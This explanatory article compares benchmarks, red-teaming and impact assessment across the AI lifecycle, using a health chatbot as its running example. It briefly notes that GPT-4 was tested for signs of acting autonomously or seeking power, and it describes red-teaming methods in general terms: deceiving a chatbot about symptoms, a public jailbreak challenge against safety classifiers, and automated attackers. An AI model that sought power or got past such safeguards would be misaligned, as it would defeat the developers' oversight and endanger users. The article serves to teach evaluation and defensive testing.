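# Benchmarks, Red-Teaming and Impact Assessment: Where Each Fits in the AI Development Lifecycle

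## What are the three methods, and what are the stages of an AI project?

AI evaluation means measuring what an AI system can do, how it fails and how it affects people, usually to help someone decide whether to build, sell, buy or restrict it. Policy documents often mention three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems under the same conditions. Red-teaming is an organised attempt, by people or machines, to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developer can fix the fault. An impact assessment is a structured study of a system's expected or actual effects on people and society.

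Some writers on AI policy use impact assessment, red-teaming and auditing as synonyms, while others treat them as quite distinct, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation. The differences are easier to see in a single product, such as a chatbot that answers questions about health.

### One chatbot, three questions

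A benchmark would show how often the chatbot gives sound advice on cases that experts have already worked through, and whether it does better than its rivals. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built such a benchmark from 100 real consultations in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians then wrote 1,000 variants of those cases. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. Because the ratings were settled in advance, the team could score dozens of systems against the same standard. Depending on the model, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The constant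 conditions also let the team change one thing at a time. Every model's score fell when physicians altered details that should not have affected the advice.

These cases came from doctors, though, and use doctors' language, so a good score on them is more useful to a hospital than to a worried parent.

Red-teamers instead look for advice that could hurt someone. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions of the sort people type into a search engine to four public chatbots, mostly in late 2024. Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written which. Depending on the chatbot, they rated 21.6% to 43.2% of answers as problematic and 5% to 13% as unsafe. Newer models have since replaced those four, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still instructive.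 A physician could flag any danger, including one nobody had anticipated. The instructions gave the example of a chatbot that recommends salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. Draelos and colleagues argue that there are practically limitless ways to give bad medical advice, and that a benchmark which penalises only the errors its writers recorded will miss most of them.

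This was a mild form of red-teaming. Nobody tried to trick the chatbots, only one physician judged each question, and the result was a set of rates, much like a benchmark's. A more aggressive team would have lied about symptoms, or posed as a nurse and pressed for a dose until the chatbot provided one.

An impact assessment examines how a system's answers affect the people who receive them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of one such effect with 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models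 did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The transcripts suggest two reasons for the chatbot users' poor results. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and users did not reliably adopt the correct suggestions they received. A physician who read only the chatbot's answers to complete, well-written cases would have seen little of these problems.

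A trial with invented scenarios still tests only a small part of what an impact assessment can cover. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives organisations guidance on assessing how a system's present and foreseeable uses affect individuals, groups and society. For the health chatbot, that could include who loses access to a human doctor and who makes money from the advice. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) describes research in which six chatbots were asked common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Such an answer could steer a family towards a commercial clinic even if every statement in it were true.

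### Six stages and a claim about timing

The AI lifecycle is the sequence of stages that an AI project passes through. Accounts differ in how they divide it. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks in the AI Lifecycle*, a one-page diagram from December 2025 by the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, has six stages:

1. Define goal. The team states its reason for building the model, usually as a desired outcome or a business priority. For the health chatbot this might be fewer needless visits to emergency departments.
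2. Gather data. The team collects or produces the data that will train the model.
3. Model selection. The team chooses a type of model and trains it on those data.
4. Model building. The team tests the trained model against the goal and checks it for common problems such as bias.
5. Deployment. The model goes into applications and other systems where people can use it.
6. Monitoring. Testing continues in real use, with red-teaming as the diagram's one named example.

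A feedback loop runs back from the last stage because developers may retrain the model if monitoring finds a fault. The diagram's labels can be slightly misleading, since training happens under "model selection" and "model building" consists largely of testing.

The diagram also describes when the methods are used, in the same words as the primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025), also by Aspen Digital. According to both, benchmarks are special because people use them earlier in development, notably when defining a project's goals, while other tools, "like impact assessment and red-teaming", come into use "after AI models have been built and deployed". There is a reasonable basis for this distinction. A benchmark can serve as a target before any model exists, and it is quick to run, so developers can make fixes sooner. A red team needs something to attack, and assessing actual effects on people requires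 actual users. *Benchmarks 101* also accepts the criticism that benchmarks measure performance "in the lab" and calls for a mix of methods.

The phrase "built and deployed" treats two separate moments as one. Building ends once there is a trained model that somebody can test. Deployment is the first real use, which may happen inside the company that made the system, before its release to customers or the public. The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, has a lifecycle for AI in health care that puts a verification and validation phase after model building and tuning and before deployment. Monitoring and the evaluation of real-world performance come later, as separate phases. A health chatbot that followed this sequence would go through organised testing after it was built but before it was deployed.

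Red-teaming almost necessarily comes after a system is built, but it can happen before deployment. In one prominent case, OpenAI contracted outside experts to red-team its GPT-4 model before release, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Impact assessment may start even before building, since a study of expected effects needs only a plan, and ISO's guidance covers the entire lifecycle. How often the two methods are used only after building or deployment depends on what developers and assessors do in practice.

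### Scope and independence

Tests differ in scope as well as timing. Bogen compares assessments by how broad a question they are meant to answer, on a scale from exploratory to specific.

| Scope | What the inquiry covers | An example from Bogen | The health chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any harm, including harms on nobody's list | Open-ended red-teaming | Patients and nurses try it freely and report whatever worries them |
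| Structured | The harms in a defined taxonomy | Evaluation against a government list of generative AI risks | Assessors work through privacy, discrimination, dangerous advice and so on |
| Focused | One known harm, from several angles | A study of a system's impact on elections | Researchers combine tests, transcripts and interviews to see whether it delays emergency care |
| Specific | One harm, with a set metric or requirement | A technical test of a model's toxicity | Testers count how often it fails to send a feverish newborn to hospital |

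Benchmarks belong at the specific end of the scale almost by definition. Impact assessments tend to be broader, though they can include something as specific as a single ratio. Red-teaming has no fixed place on the scale, which causes confusion. For discovering unforeseen harms, Bogen advises a broad and varied group of testers who can test freely in realistic scenarios. Specialists with precise definitions and a protocol may be better at checking a particular safeguard. An instruction to "red-team the chatbot" therefore leaves out most of what the testers need to know, and Bogen considers many legal and policy requirements for red-teaming too vague to be useful.

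Narrow questions produce answers that are hard to ignore. The Gender Shades study measured how often commercial systems misidentified gender from faces, broken down by gender and skin tone, and its researchers credit that defined metric with prompting three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially. But a narrow test can find only what its designers thought to look for. Open exploration can reveal the unexpected, although its findings are easy to dismiss. Critics point to the lack of proper sampling or controls, and an organisation exploring its own product can easily avoid awkward topics.

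That last problem concerns who does the testing, which Bogen rates on a separate scale of independence. Assessors are more independent when the organisation under review has less control over which systems they examine, what they may ask and what they may publish. Staff who test their own company's product have little independence but excellent access, including to unreleased systems. They may also favour methods that make the product look good, and Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from internal tests.

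Outside firms under contract fall somewhere in the middle, depending on the terms of the contract. When the auditing company ORCAA reviewed software from HireVue, which sells automated job assessments, HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. Academics who audited a similar company, pymetrics, published their contract, which barred the company from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information.

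Journalists, academics and advocacy groups are the most independent. They usually have no access to unreleased systems, so they can begin only once a product is public. This matters for Aspen Digital's claim, because the same method may come early or late depending on who applies it. Draelos and colleagues tested chatbots after release through the public websites, as a patient would. The developers could have run the same 222 questions months earlier. For clarity, Bogen's framework does not distinguish between testing before and after deployment, although the report recommends both.

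### The average case and the worst case

The methods also differ in how evaluators choose tasks and what they do with the results. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) sorts published research by features like these and identifies six traditions. In benchmarking, the tasks are typically fixed and have objective answers, and the evaluator reports an average. Because every system faces the same conditions, a difference in scores should reflect a difference between the systems. Red-teaming falls under what the paper calls "evals", which are evaluations concerned mainly with safety. Here a tester often works interactively, choosing each question based on the last answer. There is usually no answer key, so a person has to judge whether a response is harmful, and the result of interest is the worst behaviour the tester could produce.

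The two approaches can give very different results because a random sample can miss rare failures. Suppose the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in a share *p* of conversations, and an evaluator draws *n* conversations at random. The chance of seeing no dangerous advice is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000 and *n* is 1,000, that chance is about 90%. Yet Draelos and colleagues put the number of Americans who ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month at 43 million. If each asked one question a month, the same failure rate would mean about 4,300 dangerous answers a month. A red team deliberately tests the topics where it expects failures, such as infants, overdoses and drug interactions.

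A red team cannot supply *p*. Finding a failure gives developers something concrete to train against, but reveals little about how common the failure is among ordinary users. Burden and colleagues stress that finding no failures does not prove a system is safe. Red-teaming and benchmarks also overlap. Some researchers have used language models to write large standard sets of safety questions, which turns what would otherwise be red-team material into a benchmark, and the test by Wu and colleagues is a benchmark entirely about harm.

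Studies of real-world impact are a separate tradition in this scheme. Their methods come from medicine and the social sciences, and they often compare people who have an AI system's help with people who do not, as Bean and colleagues did. Only four (3.2%) of the more than 125 papers in the survey by Burden and colleagues measured real-world impact, while 72 (57%) were benchmarking and 13 (10%) were safety evaluations such as red-teaming. The rest tested hypotheses about how systems behave, measured underlying abilities with tools from psychology, or sought engineering-style guarantees. A few papers fell into more than one category.

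These shares come from a sample that Burden and colleagues picked by hand, aiming for variety over completeness and concentrating on the last five years. They warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented because of the field's attention to language models, though their deliberate search for unusual work could have had the opposite effect. CSET also points out that many evaluations of language models are never published, and these could easily include companies' internal red-teaming. The survey is therefore decent evidence that researchers publish far more benchmarks than impact studies, but weak evidence of how developers divide their effort.

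Burden and colleagues say impact studies are scarce because experiments with people are ethically and practically demanding and progress more slowly than AI does. When the trial by Bean and colleagues appeared in February 2026, newer models had already overtaken the ones it tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+).

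## How do benchmarks shape an AI project before anything is built?

A team can choose a benchmark while it is still planning its model. That choice then influences what data the team collects, what kind of model it picks and how it trains that model.

### From a test to a target

Most projects start with an aim that nobody can measure yet. The makers of a health chatbot may want fewer needless visits to emergency departments, but they could check that only with a finished product and thousands of patients. Until then they need a substitute, which might be an existing test, such as Wu and colleagues' benchmark, or a new one written by emergency doctors. They set a threshold, say severe errors in fewer than 3% of cases, and the score becomes the project's working definition of success. Engineers collect training data that resemble the test cases, choose the type of model that does best on them,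 and during training keep the changes that raise the score. If the score turns out to be a poor predictor of needless visits, they may not find out until patients are using the product.

The ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests is a public example of a benchmark changing what developers work on. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. By the end of that year the foundation knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on the test, and several large companies' laboratories had told it about internal efforts (ARC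 Prize, 2024).

The ARC-AGI benchmark influenced which data and models teams chose. OpenAI trained an early version of its o3 model on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the model scored 75.7% on a hidden set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o scored 5%. After a harder second version of the benchmark came out in March 2025, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won that year's contest with 24.03%. The team generated artificial puzzles as training data and fine-tuned a model with only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which NVIDIA reports beat far larger and more expensive models. The contest's limit on computing power also influenced the design, because it made a small, specialised model attractive.

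### CASP and AlphaFold

The best-known test to have driven a scientific advance is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest biologists have run every two years since 1994 to see how well computers can predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which can take months or years to work out in a laboratory. The organisers give teams only the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published.

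The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and work out what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then average the four percentages. A prediction with 50%, 80%, 90% and 100% would score 80.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its system AlphaFold in CASP in 2018 and came first. It then redesigned the system, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92. The organisers considered 90 roughly comparable with laboratory methods. Aspen Digital credits the benchmark with inspiring AlphaFold's creation. That is plausible but may give the contest slightly too much credit, because biologists had wanted to predict protein shapes for decades before DeepMind existed, and AlphaFold also depended on training data from a large public archive of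 known structures. CASP added an agreed measure of progress and a regular deadline.

CASP was also an unusually good target. Its score measured something very close to what biologists wanted, and nobody could have trained on the answers because they hadn't been published. Few AI benchmarks have both advantages. Still, the score didn't cover everything biologists needed, since they can't tell from a single static shape how a protein moves or which drugs will bind to it.

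### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

The third version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

The scoring rule behind these figures is strict. A model scores (*h*/*a*)² on each level it completes, where *h* is the number of actions a good human tester needed and *a* is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that completed the first level of four games out of 55 as efficiently as the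 human, and completed nothing else, would score about 0.5% overall.

The human standard also depends on how human performance is measured. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score still puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters,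 the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had old material summarised instead. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that provider-specific settings make comparisons less fair. In September, ARC Prize published results for both kinds of setup. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it saves, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. The gap between the two remained in the year-end results that Faisal (2026) describes in *ARC Prize 2026*, when GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%.

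| Model | Result from | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | not given | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

A score therefore describes a model together with its harness. Researchers who want to compare models under identical conditions have reason to prefer the standard setup, but the adapted setup is closer to how people use these models in real products. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. On the standard setup, Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, 81.2% to 70.3%. A summary table from ARC Prize puts GPT-6.2 ahead, 100% to 97.72%, but it gives one figure per model and does not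 state the setup.

Scores from different columns are not comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that after the September launch many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still a large improvement. The same article notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, so in this test the handling of memory mattered more than reasoning effort.

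Results from a harness are weaker evidence about a model when researchers have written strategies for particular games into it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a harness developed on three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one further game but stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's adapter relies on general features that any developer can switch on, so its results are better evidence about the model.

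### How precise is a score?

Even with a fixed harness, a score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 independent questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 3.5 points. The model's success rate on an unlimited supply of similar questions could thus plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

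A rival model that scored 82% on another 500 questions of the same kind would not have been shown to be better, because the interval for the difference between the two scores is about ±5 points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question helps narrow that interval, since some questions are hard for every model. Adding questions also helps, but halving the interval takes four times as many. Two models whose scores really are equal may still differ considerably in real work.

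The formula assumes that questions are independent, but Wu and colleagues' 1,000 variants come from only 100 cases, and a model that misunderstands a case will probably fail several of its variants. Treating them as 1,000 separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is. The formula does not apply directly to ARC-AGI-3, which awards partial marks, but the hidden set used for most published scores has only 55 games, so each game is worth 1.8 points.

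The interval also covers only sampling error. Changing the harness changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, more than eight times the margin in the example above, and adding more questions would not have revealed this effect.

### Benchmarks after the start

As Aspen Digital says, teams use benchmarks unusually early, but they also return to them at nearly every stage. In its account of the lifecycle, teams test the trained model against the goal at the fourth stage.

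A team choosing somebody else's model to build on can run its test on every candidate and compare the scores with the prices. Public bodies do something similar when they buy AI. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists procurement guidelines among the places where benchmark results now influence decisions. During training, developers save successive copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and test them to see whether the latest changes helped. The Next Web reports that Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, told *Fortune* that checkpoints, harnesses and grading are often still changing in the hours before a launch.

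Companies use benchmark scores as advertising when they release a model. The second paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of hacking ability. ARC-AGI scores have become standard in such documents. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counts four leading companies that reported them in 2025. Companies choose which results to show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's charts for its November models as "somewhat selected" to look good.

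Companies can also choose which run to report. *Fortune* found that OpenAI had altered five figures in the GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and setups. That may well be true, but the variation also makes benchmaxxing tempting. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five would on average be 2.3 points too high. The evidence of intent in OpenAI's case is mixed, because some of the edits raised a competitor's scores. Chen suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would make such cases easier to judge.

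A benchmark may be the first test a project uses and also the one it uses most often. After release, developers rerun benchmarks as regression tests after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. The makers of a health chatbot, for example, might keep a set of questions about feverish newborns and run it whenever they alter the model or its instructions. Developers build some of these sets from failures that red-teamers found.

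### Where benchmarks fail

A project that adopts a poor benchmark as its target will spend months getting better at the wrong thing. The simplest fault is an answer key with errors. Researchers found that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular collection of graduate-level questions, had wrong or unsupportable answers. Aspen Digital blames the way questions were reviewed. An expert who answered all the biology and chemistry questions correctly might score only about 70% on them, and a model that did much better would have to be reproducing the mistakes.

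Maintainers can correct or remove faulty items, but someone must then rerun older models before their scores can be compared with new ones. It is better to catch faults in advance. The ARC-AGI-3 team had ten people try each game, watched recordings to see where they got stuck, and returned the game to its developer if fewer than two people finished it.

Even with an accurate answer key, a benchmark can mislead if its test cases leave people out. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, looks different on light and dark skin. According to Aspen Digital, many dermatology AI models score highly on a widely used collection of skin images, but popular models performed significantly worse on darker skin when researchers tested them on a benchmark that reports results by skin tone. An average can hide this gap. If a model is right on 90% of 450 images of light skin and 60% of 50 images of dark skin, its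 overall score is still 87%. Reporting the two groups separately would expose the problem, but with only 50 images of dark skin, the 95% confidence interval for that group would be about ±14 percentage points. A better benchmark would include more images of dark skin and report each group's results separately.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make a model seem able to solve problems when it is recalling the answers. ARC Prize found a sign of contamination when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on earlier ARC-AGI puzzles. The prompt presented the grids as numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests that ARC-AGI material was well represented in the model's training data, though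 it doesn't prove that the model had seen any hidden answers, since it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles.

The usual defence is a private test set, but *ARC-AGI-3* explains why that may no longer be enough. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles hold few surprises for the model, even though nobody has leaked them. The foundation behind the benchmark believes something like this happened to its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. For the third, it released only 25 games and kept 110 private, which it made harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Half of the private games are used to test commercial models over the internet, which leaves a small risk of leaks. The other half are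 for the foundation's contest and are guarded more closely.

A drawback of keeping a benchmark's questions secret is that outsiders cannot examine them and find errors, as they could with Humanity's Last Exam.

The hardest problem is validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A benchmark can have correct answers, balanced cases and no leaks and still be a poor measure of the ability people care about. Weidinger and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to predicting how deployed systems will perform, partly because developers design general-purpose AI for open-ended use and measure it against vague targets such as "general intelligence". They cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with it. People can also read too much into a valid result. Aspen Digital suggests that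 early AI successes on radiology benchmarks may have discouraged people from becoming radiologists, who are now in short supply.

Weidinger and colleagues propose to keep revising the measures in light of experience. For example, if monitoring shows that users often misunderstand working code written by AI, developers can add a readability test. The researchers compare this to car safety in Europe, where the idea of a safe car came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

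ARC-AGI has developed in this way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the last one had revealed. The series is meant to measure the distance between AI and human-level general intelligence, yet when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model had reached that level. The foundation now plans a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. A sceptic might call this moving the goalposts. The sceptic's view and ARC Prize's both have some merit. A near-perfect score is real evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, which almost no model could do in March, but it can't settle whether the model can do everything else that people can.

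### Who chooses the target?

A popular benchmark attracts money and talent, so whoever writes it has some influence over what AI becomes good at. Aspen Digital observes that AI researchers' goals have historically driven the choice of benchmarks more than the wishes of the public or of experts in other fields. CASP, which biologists set up for their own purposes, was a fortunate exception.

Convenience also affects the choice. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that current models improve fastest where a computer can check every answer, and predicts that investment will go first to areas with the necessary data and good returns. That favours mathematics and programming over tasks such as comforting a frightened patient. Benchmarks can also be expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup cost $26,098, and in 2022 a single round of HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, cost $38,000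 in fees for the commercial models alone. A patients' association could write good questions for a health chatbot but might struggle to pay for running them on every new model.

The people who choose a target also decide which mistakes count. An insurer might judge the health chatbot by how many needless emergency visits it prevents. A chatbot could do very well on that measure by telling everyone to stay at home. A parent with a feverish newborn would want the test to count the necessary visits that the chatbot prevented.

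## What does red-teaming find, and at which stages is it done?

Red-teaming takes its name from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). In the 1980s America's National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. AI companies and governments have since adapted the practice to chatbots, image generators and other AI products.

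### The steps of an exercise

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises outside testers. The paper and some more recent guides give enough detail to follow a red-teaming exercise on the health chatbot from start to finish.

The developer first sets the scope, meaning the harms that testers should look for. Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area of testing a hypothesis about what the risk is, whom it affects and who would cause it. For the chatbot, one hypothesis might be that a tired parent gets the wrong dose of a painkiller for a baby, and another that someone gets help poisoning a relative. The second involves an attacker, so the developer also has to decide what the attacker knows and can do, a description that security specialists call a threat model.

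The hypotheses influence the choice of testers. A paediatric nurse would readily notice a wrong dose, while someone experienced in getting past safeguards would be better at testing whether the model would help a poisoner. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and biased portrayals. The company also considers testers' languages, ages and locations.

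Testers then need access to some version of the system. The ordinary app comes closest to what customers experience, while a direct connection to the model lets testers send messages automatically. The developer also gives them written instructions, which may describe the product, its existing safeguards and the most important risks.

Some testers write every message by hand, and others use software to generate large numbers of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running the software first and then having experts look for what it missed, particularly failures that depend on context or take several steps to appear. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks.

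Engineers can do little about a failure they cannot reproduce, so testers record the conversation, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for the rating. Testers need a fuller record for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a calendar. The chatbot might send a patient's medical history to the wrong clinic and then tell her only that it had booked an appointment. The chat transcript would show nothing wrong, so the *Guide* recommends also logging every tool use.

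OpenAI's testers often grade the severity of a failure on a simple scale, such as low, medium or high. Recommending a tenfold overdose for a baby would be graded high, and a brusque reply would be graded low. The grade doesn't reflect how often the failure happens.

The grades help the developer decide what to repair first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for repair deadlines based on severity, retests to confirm that repairs worked, and criteria for recognising a systemic fault behind individual findings. Correcting a single wrong drug dose may be enough, but if the chatbot gets the doses of ten drugs wrong whenever the patient is an infant, correcting those ten probably won't make its infant doses of other drugs any safer.

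The *Guide* recommends retesting by turning each successful attack into an automated regression test that every new version must pass before release. The developer should also retest ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refused to discuss babies would pass every test about infant doses. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, most of the severe errors were omissions, so a repair that makes the chatbot withhold needed advice could easily do more harm than the original fault.

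Organisations do not always follow through like this. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. The interviews revealed organisational resistance and inertia, and some harms to vulnerable users went unseen until after deployment. The sample is small and from one country, but the resistance is unsurprising because a red team creates work for colleagues who are trying to launch a product.

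### Open searches and fixed tests

Bogen's distinction between exploring for unforeseen harms and checking a particular safeguard affects much more of an exercise's design than the choice of testers.

Open-ended red-teaming needs testers who will use the system in ways its makers would not, and instructions that leave them free to do so. When outside testers tried the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model occasionally and unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. A test of its answers' accuracy could easily have missed this. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers especially useful for new kinds of product, for which no reliable benchmark exists and nobody has enough experience to know what a good one would measure.

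A safeguard test, by contrast, needs everyone to attack the same protection and the organisers to decide beforehand what counts as success. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge like this with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with independent security researchers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the target was a set of new classifiers, programs that screen a chatbot's messages for dangerous content, on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to HackerOne, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, and four teams shared $55,000 for getting past the protection. The organisers learned a good deal about the classifiers, which dealt with weapons of mass destruction, but nothing about the quality of the model's advice on other subjects, such as parenting.

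The wording of red-teaming instructions affects how often attacks succeed, even when everything else stays the same. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite them for three areas of harm, each at three levels of detail. The same automated attacker then used each of the 45 versions to make 100 attacks on each of five models, 22,500 in all. Changing the area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31).

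Attacks sometimes succeeded less often when the instructions were more precise. On one well-guarded model, the success rate was 13.9% when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific weapon. A team that tested only the worst case it could think of might therefore have overestimated the model's safety.

Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% for those without, but this comparison is weaker evidence because other features of the templates that included examples may explain part of the difference. The attackers were also machines, and people may respond differently to instructions, although the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a frontier model.

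### What does an attack success rate mean?

Many exercises summarise their results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of targeted harms) for which the testers got the forbidden result. Two calculations show why this rate is hard to interpret.

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and find no failure. As with the randomly drawn conversations earlier, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which that chance is only 5%:

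(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. Lowering this upper bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

Even this bound applies only to attempts like the testers'. Red-teamers learn from each answer and concentrate on what they expect to go wrong, so their attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of what users do. Dividing HackerOne's few successful teams by its 300,000 exchanges therefore would not give a failure rate.

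The second calculation concerns persistence. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in 100. One team could therefore correctly report a success rate of 1% by counting successful attempts, while another team testing the same system could correctly report 63% by allowing 100 tries at each harmful goal and counting the goals it reached. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who asks once, and the higher one to an attacker who can try many times.

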